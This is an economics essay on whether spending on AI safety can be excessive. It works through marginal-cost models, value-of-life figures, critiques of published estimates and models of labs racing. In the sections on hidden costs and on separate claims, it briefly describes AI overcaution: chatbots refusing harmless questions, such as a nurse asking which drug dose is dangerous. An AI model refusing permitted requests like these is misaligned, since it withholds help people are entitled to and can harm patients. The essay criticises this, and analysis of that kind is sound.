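# Can Spending on AI Safety Be Socially Excessive, and How Would We Know?

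## What does it mean to spend too much on safety?

AI safety is the effort to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause or might cause, from wrong medical advice to the loss of human control over very capable machines. It takes money, computing power and time that people could use for other things. Economists can therefore treat it like brakes or fire doors, which a society can buy too little or too much of. Most economists who have modelled AI risk conclude that society spends too little on safety. Fewer have asked when it could spend too much, and answering that question requires a definition of "too much".

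The usual definition of spending too much on safety comes from the economics of accidents. According to a FindLaw survey of the field, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that, justice aside, accident law should aim to reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them, including administration and insurance costs. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, uses a shorter version, the cost of care plus expected accident losses, where an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

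Shavell gives the example of an accident that would cost 100. With no care, its probability is 15 percent, so the total expected cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent, for a total of 14. High care is better than no care, but it is still too much because it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces the expected loss by only 2.

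### The marginal rule

The social optimum is the level of spending at which one more dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, counting everyone affected. Economists call spending beyond that level overinvestment, because each additional dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose that AI would cause an expected loss of $100 billion if nobody spent anything on safety, and that spending x billion dollars reduces the loss to 100e^(-x/10) billion. The numbers are invented, but it is common to assume that each extra billion removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, so early spending does the most good. The next dollar prevents 10e^(-x/10) dollars of harm. This equals one dollar when x = 10 ln 10, or about 23, so each dollar spent beyond about $23 billion prevents less than a dollar of harm.

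| Spending ($ billion) | Remaining expected loss ($ billion) | Total cost ($ billion) | Harm the next dollar prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | $10.00 |
| 6.9 | 50 | 56.9 | $5.00 |
| 23 | 10 | 33 | $1.00 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 41.8 | $0.18 |

Spending $40 billion on safety is excessive in this example, even though it prevents about $98 billion of harm. Raising spending from $23 billion to $40 billion costs $17 billion and prevents only about $8 billion more harm, so the total cost (spending plus remaining harm) rises from $33 billion to about $42 billion. Asking whether the programme does more good than harm would not reveal this excess, because the answer is yes at any level of spending up to almost $100 billion.

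Benefit-cost ratios mislead in the other direction. Spending $6.9 billion prevents an average of about seven dollars of harm per dollar, compared with about four at the optimum. The smaller programme therefore looks better, although it leaves society $24 billion worse off than the optimum would. *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, a commentary on the US government's instructions for judging regulations, warns against reading such ratios as net benefits. It recommends reporting total and incremental net benefits for rules of different strictness. Of these two figures, the incremental one would reveal overinvestment.

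The rule depends on diminishing returns. If a safeguard works only when complete, the harm prevented by the next dollar is a poor guide at low levels of spending. A half-built containment system, for example, may contain nothing. In such cases, the analyst has to compare whole programmes.

### Whose losses count

Counting everyone affected matters because the people who decide how much to spend on safety seldom bear all of the harm. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Harvard University's *Legal Theory*, a teaching text on law and economics, gives the example of an $80 device for catching sparks. Without it, there is a 1 percent chance of a fire that would cost a neighbour $10,000, an expected loss of $100. Buying the device would leave the two households $20 better off together, but an owner who would not have to compensate the neighbour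 will not buy it.

An AI company can be in the owner's position. If the company in the worked example bears only a fifth of the loss, its expected loss is 20e^(-x/10) billion dollars and it stops spending at x = 6.9, where another dollar would prevent five dollars of harm, four of which would fall on other people. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) uses the same structure to model a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence against cyberattacks. A planner who also counts other people's losses solves the same problem as the company but with a larger danger, five times larger if the company bears a fifth of the loss. The planner never deploys more AI than the company would and sometimes deploys none, so caution can mean using AI less as well as spending more.

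Some companies have promised to look beyond their own share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the AI developer's planned sale of stock, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. A company that took such a duty seriously would go past 6.9 in the example. How far past depends on the weight it gives to outsiders, which the duty does not specify.

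Comparing harm with spending also requires measuring both in the same unit, which is awkward when the harm is death. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. The R Street Institute, a think tank, uses a Department of Transportation example in which each person will pay $1,000 to lower their yearly risk of dying by one in 10,000. Together, 10,000 such people would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Analysts in the 1960s and 1970s used lost earnings instead, and many people still confuse the two measures.

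The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says it puts no dollar value on individual lives and only estimates what people pay for small reductions in risk. The figure is less settled than its wide use suggests. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its two-year-old guidance on estimating the figure, while still describing it as widely used in benefit-cost analysis.

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a safeguard that costs $50 million a year has to prevent five deaths a year to pay for itself on deaths alone. Any deaths the safeguard causes count against it at the same value. The R Street Institute notes that abolishing transport would end road deaths but would probably kill people in other ways. An AI safeguard that delayed a useful drug would likewise have to be judged on both the deaths it prevented and the deaths it caused.

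### What counts as spending, and who pays

Most people picture research when they think of safety spending. Computing power is the scarce input for research inside an AI company, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where extra computing power for safety should come from. It can come only from the chips that serve customers or the chips that develop more capable models. Gan's reference company gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Customers lose services now if the extra comes from their share, and wait longer for better models if it comes from capability research.

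Donors and taxpayers pay for research outside the companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports one research institute's funding commitments for 2025. The institute's backers include Coefficient Giving, which *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes as by far the field's biggest funder. Public grants tend to be smaller. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that will each receive up to $165,000 a year through a coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute.

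Safeguards are the protections around a particular product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and monitor them for misuse after release. The developer pays first and recovers what it can from customers through prices. Developers bear the cost of compliance work in much the same way. This work includes the documents, audits and incident reports that show a company is managing its risks. Taxpayers pay for the regulator's side. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without being legally required to.

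Losses from delay and withheld answers are harder to see because they don't appear in any budget. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The people who would have used the model also lose its benefits during the delay. When a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous, the refusal harms the nurse and perhaps the patient. A society could therefore spend too much on safety even if its safety budgets were small, and comparing budgets alone would not reveal it.

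### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who complains that the AI industry spends too much on safety may mean that the total is too high, that one component is too high, that one actor spends too much, or that the money is badly spent. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The claim about the total is the hardest to establish, because it concerns the last dollar across every form of spending and everyone who pays. Budget shares are not enough to establish it. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI, and that Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Either share could be above or below the optimum, depending on the size of the danger and how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

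Spending on one part of AI safety can be excessive even when total safety spending is too low. For example, chatbots might refuse far too many harmless questions while research on controlling advanced systems is underfunded. In that case, it would be right to both reduce the refusals and increase total spending.

For a single actor, whether spending is excessive depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company in the worked example spends $15 billion. Its shareholders can fairly object, because spending plus the company's own share of the loss comes to $19.5 billion, compared with $16.9 billion if it had spent only $6.9 billion. Society as a whole is nearly $20 billion better off than it would be if the company had spent $6.9 billion, and would still gain from a further $8 billion of spending. Counting more victims does not always raise the right level of spending for a company. In *Market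 Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), including harm to consumers can lower it, because companies that invest less in safety also produce less, and lower output leads to fewer accidents.

Safety spending is misallocated if the same money could buy more safety, or if the same safety could be bought for less. In Gan's model, computing power for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. A chip does the same direct work in safety research whichever source it came from, but the services that customers lose can differ. In the baseline, taking the chip from capability research reduces those services less if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of the computing power once the push for more capable models is over. Above that share, taking it from customers reduces them less. A regulator who chose the wrong source would sacrifice more services than necessary,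 but would not necessarily be devoting too much computing power to safety.

Wasteful spending should not always be cut, so a critic who shows only that half the money is wasted has not shown that the total is too high. Suppose that half of every safety dollar in the worked example goes to useless work and nobody can prevent this. The expected loss becomes 100e^(-x/20), and the optimum rises from $23 billion to $32 billion, because so much harm is left to prevent that even half-wasted dollars are worth spending. If nine-tenths of each dollar is wasted, the optimum falls to zero. For a curve of this shape, the optimum never exceeds about $37 billion at any level of waste, so $40 billion is too much in every case.

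### Everyday and catastrophic harms

AI safety covers both everyday harms, such as bad advice and toxic output, and catastrophic ones, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI. A single verdict on safety spending would average over both, and there are good reasons to judge them separately.

Optimal safety spending is harder to estimate for catastrophic harms than for everyday ones, partly because there is less direct evidence. Everyday harms happen often, so a company can change a filter, count the complaints and estimate how much harm the last dollar prevented. Nobody can do that with an event that has never happened and might happen only once. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while evidence on risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, laboratory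 studies and theory. Any estimate of optimal spending to prevent a catastrophe therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which is disputed.

The stakes also differ, because a company can compensate a customer for bad advice but could not pay for a catastrophe, and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to compensate. With so much to lose, even a small probability can justify heavy spending. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of yearly consumption even on a very low estimate of existential risk. Both estimates concern catastrophic risk, so they don't help decide how often a chatbot should decline medical questions.

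Much of the spending also reduces only one kind of harm. A filter for insults, for example, does little against a system that escapes its developers' control. Suppose the $100 billion expected loss consists of $20 billion of everyday harm and $80 billion of catastrophic harm, and that each responds only to its own spending, at the same rate as before. The optimum is then about $7 billion for everyday harm and $21 billion for catastrophic harm. A society that spends $20 billion on everyday harm and $5 billion on catastrophic harm spends slightly less than the optimal total of $27.7 billion, but nearly three times the optimum on everyday harm. Dividing the same $25 billion optimally would lower the total cost from $76 billion to $48 billion. Adding the missing $2.7 billion would save only another $0.2 billion.

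## How much does cost-benefit analysis say to spend?

The estimate that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worth spending against catastrophic AI risk comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Jones, a Stanford economist, uses a small model to calculate how much consumption a purely selfish person would give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Under Jones's central assumptions, the answer is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, though it is zero in a third of the simulations. The large figures include ten years of benefit but only one year of cost. When the full cost is included, the best level of spending under the central assumptions is zero, and it is large only if the risk is several times higher or safety work is much more productive.

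### A choice between consumption and survival

The model has one representative person, who has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. At the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the central case, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of life, worth V, discounted by a factor β because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

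u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

At the best choice, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that dollar would buy if spent on safety. This is the marginal rule again, applied to a single very large harm.

Jones rearranges the condition to show what drives the answer. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, then

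s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum. The risk is 1%. The value of life is the usual $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

That calculation treats effectiveness as fixed, when it should depend on how much society already spends. The full model therefore specifies a curve for the risk:

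δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α based on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent its whole GDP on the problem for one year.

| Assumption | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
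| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk is realised (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the central values, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers optimal spending to 8.3 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9 percent. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent.

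Jones then drew 10 million combinations of assumptions at random and solved the model for each. Another set of draws added the future generation, and a third allowed a higher risk.

| Simulations | Average best spending, % of GDP | Share of runs where the best spending is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person, risk up to 2% | 8.1 | 33.1% |
| One future generation counted | 18.4 | 15.0% |
| Selfish person, risk up to 10% | 20.7 | 12.8% |

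### When the best spending is zero

The zeros matter most for the question of excess, because in those runs any spending at all is overinvestment. They arise when even the first dollar does more good as consumption. In the model this happens if u′(y) is greater than −δ′(0)βV. On Jones's risk curve −δ′(0) equals αφδ₀, and α is roughly ξT. Dividing through by u′(y) gives the condition for spending nothing:

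ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1.

Willingness to pay here means the value, in years of GDP, of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk. For a 40-year-old who faces the danger in ten years, remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The removable risk is half of 1 percent, so willingness to pay is 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

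Any one of three plausible changes to the assumptions brings the product below 1. It falls to 0.6 if spending can remove a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if a year's GDP would remove a tenth of the removable risk instead of half. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 percent. Pessimism about safety research and optimism about AI therefore lead to the same recommendation.

A third of the runs end at zero spending, but each run assumes that the planner knows the true values, which nobody does. That share is therefore not the probability that society should spend nothing. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that Jones's central case is right and that safety spending is useless, and has to choose one level of spending before finding out. Each dollar then has half the expected effect that it has in the central case, which is mathematically the same as halving the risk. Jones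 finds that with half the risk, the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP.

The average of the two separate optima, 15.8 percent and zero, is 7.9 percent, which happens to be close to the right choice. But if the planner gives the central case only a one-in-five chance, the average of the optima is about 3 percent, while the right choice is zero because the expected return on the first dollar is less than a dollar. Jones's average of 8.1 percent across the simulations summarizes what people with different information would do. It isn't a recommendation for someone who is unsure which of them is right.

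### Ten years of benefit, one year of cost

The T in the condition for spending nothing is a more serious problem for the published percentages. Willingness to pay multiplied by ξ is already the approximate value, in years of GDP, of the safety work that one year's GDP would buy. Spending is worthwhile if that value exceeds one year of GDP. Multiplying it by a T of ten counts the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one.

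Simple arithmetic in dollars can check this result. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000. On the central assumptions, spending all of it for a year would halve a removable risk of 0.5 percent, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars spent are somewhat more effective than the average, but each still prevents only about 40 cents of expected harm. Spreading the payments over a decade does not raise the benefit above the cost.

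Jones's introduction correctly divides the total willingness to pay by the number of years until the danger arrives. It starts from a willingness to pay $100,000, more than a year's income, to avoid a 1 percent risk, and concludes that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate if the danger is 10 to 20 years away. By the same reasoning, a willingness to pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk sets a ceiling of 6 percent a year for ten years. The model's central answer is 15.8 percent a year to remove only two-thirds of that risk.

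Solving the same equations with all ten years of cost included gives very different results.

| Case | Published best spending, % of GDP a year | With ten years of cost, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, selfish | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% risk, selfish | 23.2 | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counted | 29.5 | 2.7 |
| 5% risk, selfish | not given | 8.3 |
| 10% risk, selfish | not given | 15.8 |

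With the other central values unchanged, the first dollar pays for itself only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. Across the ranges in the selfish simulations, the first dollar prevents about 50 cents of harm on average, so a planner with exactly those beliefs would spend nothing. A society that followed the published advice when the initial risk was 1 percent would overinvest, paying about $134,000 per person over the decade for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

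The published percentages still hold for anyone who thinks the danger is much greater than 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Those answers are about whether AI will ever cause extinction, so it is a stretch to treat them as the risk over the next decade. If we do, they justify spending 8.3 or 15.8 percent of GDP.

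The back-of-the-envelope figure of 1.8 percent is also a total, expressed as a share of one year's output. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 0.18 percent a year, or $56 billion a year in an economy of $31 trillion.

### A case that assumes cheaper safety

A different calculation, in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, favours spending without using a formal model or giving future generations any weight. It applies the method that US agencies use for road safety to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. It starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe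 in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7 percent a year as though every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's cost.

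These are cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley get benefits of more than 20 times the cost when they assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, and use the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate.

Most of the package pays for vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance get a very small share, up to $10 billion over the whole decade. The package could be worth its cost even if some parts of it are not. However, the AI part needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion pays for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

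Shulman and Thornley differ from Jones because they assume a dollar removes more risk. If their $400 billion package removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, each dollar removes about 20 times as much as the first dollar does in Jones's central case. Both estimates rest on judgment rather than measurement. Jones picked a middle value and a wide range around it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and find it plausible that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of them.

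The shape of Jones's curve adds to the gap. On that curve, the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as productive as the average dollar would be if a full year's GDP were spent. Research funders tend to choose the most promising projects first, so the first billion could easily achieve hundreds of times more per dollar than the last billion of a $31 trillion programme. With a curve that starts more steeply, some spending would be justified at a 1 percent risk, but spending 15 percent of GDP still would not be. The section on evidence covers how to measure the productivity of safety research.

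### Current spending

The economist Jones is certain that society spends too little on AI safety. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Gilson (2026) for an article published by Stanford's business school. Gilson puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

Philanthropy is the easiest part of current spending to count. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field). Its AI safety giving of all kinds came to about $400 million in 2025, and it expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. Three other funders, Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic, gave a total of about $90 million in 2025 and expected to give $700 million in 2026.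 Together, the four expected to give roughly $1.7 billion in 2026, though this total may double count money that one funder passes through another.

A further $40 billion a year may follow, though Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes it as depending on two companies' stock market listings. Public grants are small by comparison. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million from the US National Science Foundation in 2023 as a promising step.

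Company spending is much harder to measure, because the same engineers and chips often serve both safety and the product. Anthropic describes a legal duty to outsiders in its October 2026 stock market filing, but we can't infer its safety spending from that duty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

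Safety spending by AI companies could be large enough to change the comparison. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If 5 percent of that went to safety, the share Gan assumed for a reference company, the total would be $40 billion over the life of the contracts, far more than all the philanthropic spending. This is not an estimate of what Anthropic actually spends, but it shows that a count of grants reveals little about total safety spending.

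Comparing $1.7 billion with $310 billion therefore exaggerates the shortfall. The $1.7 billion excludes company research, safeguards, compliance, delay and withheld answers, some of which reduce catastrophic risk. Jones's x includes anything people give up to reduce that risk. The Covid-19 pandemic inspired the model, and during it the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly through activity people gave up rather than through a safety budget. Even so, $1.7 billion is about a thirtieth of the $56 billion a year that the corrected back-of-the-envelope calculation supports, so the omitted items would have to be very large to close the gap.

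### Could the field use the money?

A sudden increase to $310 billion a year would run into a shortage of organisations and researchers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan, and $310 billion would fund more than 8,000 grants of that size each year. There are not 8,000 such organisations, nor nearly enough experienced researchers to staff them. When funding grows faster than new researchers can train, it mostly raises the salaries of people already in the field or goes to weaker projects. Coefficient Giving has started a programme called Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious safety initiatives, which suggests that a shortage of projects, as well as money, limits its grantmaking.

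Absorption limits are a good argument against a sudden jump in spending, but a weaker one against a high level of spending later. They also apply mainly to research done by people. A company can move chips from product development to safety tests much faster than a university can train a doctoral student, and delay needs no new staff. An extra billion for research grants could therefore be wasteful this year even if total safety spending is still too low.

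### Does a value of life extend to extinction?

Economists usually estimate the value of life from the extra pay workers accept for a yearly risk of death of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies that value to a risk a hundred times larger. People can't keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows, because they would run out of income. The model partly accounts for this by making each further cut in consumption hurt more than the last, but its starting value still comes from much smaller risks.

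Extinction also differs from a thousand separate accidents in ways that could raise the figure. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to carry on. Shulman and Thornley point out that the EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they suggest the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague. Jones's range of $5 million to $15 million covers much of this disagreement, but not the view that the end of humanity is a different kind of loss, whose value can't be estimated from wages.

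### What a sceptic should accept

Doubts about the risk matter more, because the plausible range is much wider. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three they use, and cite evidence that small wording changes in an earlier survey moved researchers' answers implausibly far. They also concede that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would make the risk in this decade lower than Ord's average implies. Doubts about how far spending can reduce the risk matter just as much. Even at a 10 percent risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk.

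How much such doubts matter depends on the size of the programme. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 0.1 percent, about a tenth of what Ord's figure implies. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, spending $10 billion over the decade is still worthwhile if it removes about 1.5 percent of that risk. Spending 1 percent of GDP every year would cost $3.1 trillion over the decade. To pay for itself, it would have to lower the risk by nearly half a percentage point, almost five times the total risk this person thinks there is.

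## Why do most models predict too little safety?

Jones, Shulman and Thornley estimate what a society should spend on safety, but AI companies make many of the decisions. Most economic models predict that companies will do too little because outsiders bear part of the harm, rivals benefit from safety research they did not pay for, and the first company to succeed wins a prize. Limited liability further reduces the incentive to spend on safety, because a company cannot pay for more damage than its assets cover.

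### Harm to outsiders and knowledge for rivals

In the worked example with a $100 billion expected loss, a company that bears a fifth of the harm stops spending at $6.9 billion, while the social optimum is about $23 billion. Free riding can produce the same shortfall even when no harm falls on outsiders. Suppose five companies share the whole loss equally, and safety research by any one protects all five. Once their combined spending reaches $6.9 billion, another dollar prevents five dollars of harm but saves the company that spends it only one dollar. No company adds to the total, although all five would be better off if each paid a fifth of $23 billion.

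The two problems compound. If outsiders bear half of the loss and the five companies share the rest equally, each company bears a tenth. Its first dollar of safety spending then only breaks even, so none of the five spends anything.

Free riding matters most for knowledge that spreads, such as a published method for detecting deception in a model. It matters less for a filter that works only in one company's product, because that company's customers get the benefit and may pay for it.

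Limited liability weakens the usual remedy of making companies pay for the harm they cause. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus and warned investors of catastrophic or existential risks. Suppose the $100 billion expected loss is a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 trillion in damage. A company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion, even if a court orders it to pay more, so its expected loss is $2 billion. The first dollar it spends on safety then saves it only 20 cents, so it spends nothing.

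### The prize for arriving first

The race argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each AI developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of arriving first weakens its incentive to be safe. A developer that gives up safety endangers everyone but keeps the whole benefit of its better chance of winning.

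Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add market structure. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still make sense for each firm because dropping out would not protect it from its rivals' mistakes. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market exceeds the critical size.

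### How much faster do rivals go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies the race among three labs during a dangerous "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize. Being a year ahead of two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from one third to 55 percent.

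Slowing down helps in this model because safety knowledge grows with time, so labs know more when they reach each dangerous level of capability. Gan calls the cumulative hazard avoided by one more month of delay the value of a month. A racing lab accepts the delay only if that value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Labs under a common rule would accept the delay at r.

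With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The term Nr accounts for 0.75 percentage points of this. It multiplies r by three because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The other 7.5 points come from business stealing. Each lab improves its odds by worsening its rivals' odds, so the industry gains nothing overall.

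| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

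Removing the reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, removing the reward closes only 39 percent of the gap. The two calculations average 65 percent. The order matters because the reward for speed and the uncounted hazard magnify each other, and neither alone would make labs go as fast as they do in the race.

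These figures describe a scenario whose most important inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8 percent, but the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent.

Gan also assumes that labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. But a lab might choose the same pace because it thinks the danger is smaller. If labs believed that the risk at full speed was about 12 percent, they would choose that same share even with no contest. Since many AI researchers put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, optimism could explain much of what Gan attributes to the prize. The remedy would then be better evidence about the danger as well as a rule.

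The common rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff, so it is not a social optimum either. Gan leaves out customers, who would wait four more years for the best models, so their interests would favour a faster pace. Gan also leaves out everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm, and counting them would favour a slower pace.

### More safety research without slowing down

Gan also imposes higher safety shares on every lab and lets the labs choose their speed.

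| Safety share of computing power | Capability research in the race | Catastrophe probability in the race | Catastrophe probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in the safety share removes 21 percentage points of risk, which is small only compared with what a common rule achieves. Racing labs also undo some of the gain by responding to the extra protection with more capability research. At the highest safety share, they put all their remaining computing power into it, and the probability of catastrophe is 53.6 percent. Solving Gan's equations with capability research held at 50 percent gives a probability of about 46 percent.

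### When would rivals stop on their own?

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it, so none of them can respond when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but also creates a hazard that could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard disappears once both have stopped.

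If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competition can push the technology only to a certain point. The leader goes at least as far as a firm whose rival never advanced from its starting point, and no further than a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. At that upper limit, a firm is willing to stop because its rival will see the decision and stop too. In one numerical example, the hazard is 0.43 per unit of time at the lower limit and 0.80 at the upper limit, so rivalry can nearly double the danger that firms accept.

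The limit can disappear if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, both firms can rationally race forever, which makes disaster certain. If detection is fast enough, both eventually stop, and under some further conditions they overshoot the limit by an amount that shrinks as the average delay gets shorter.

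The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, both firms always race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's decision has a reason to let the rival stop first. This can prevent both from stopping immediately when they otherwise would have.

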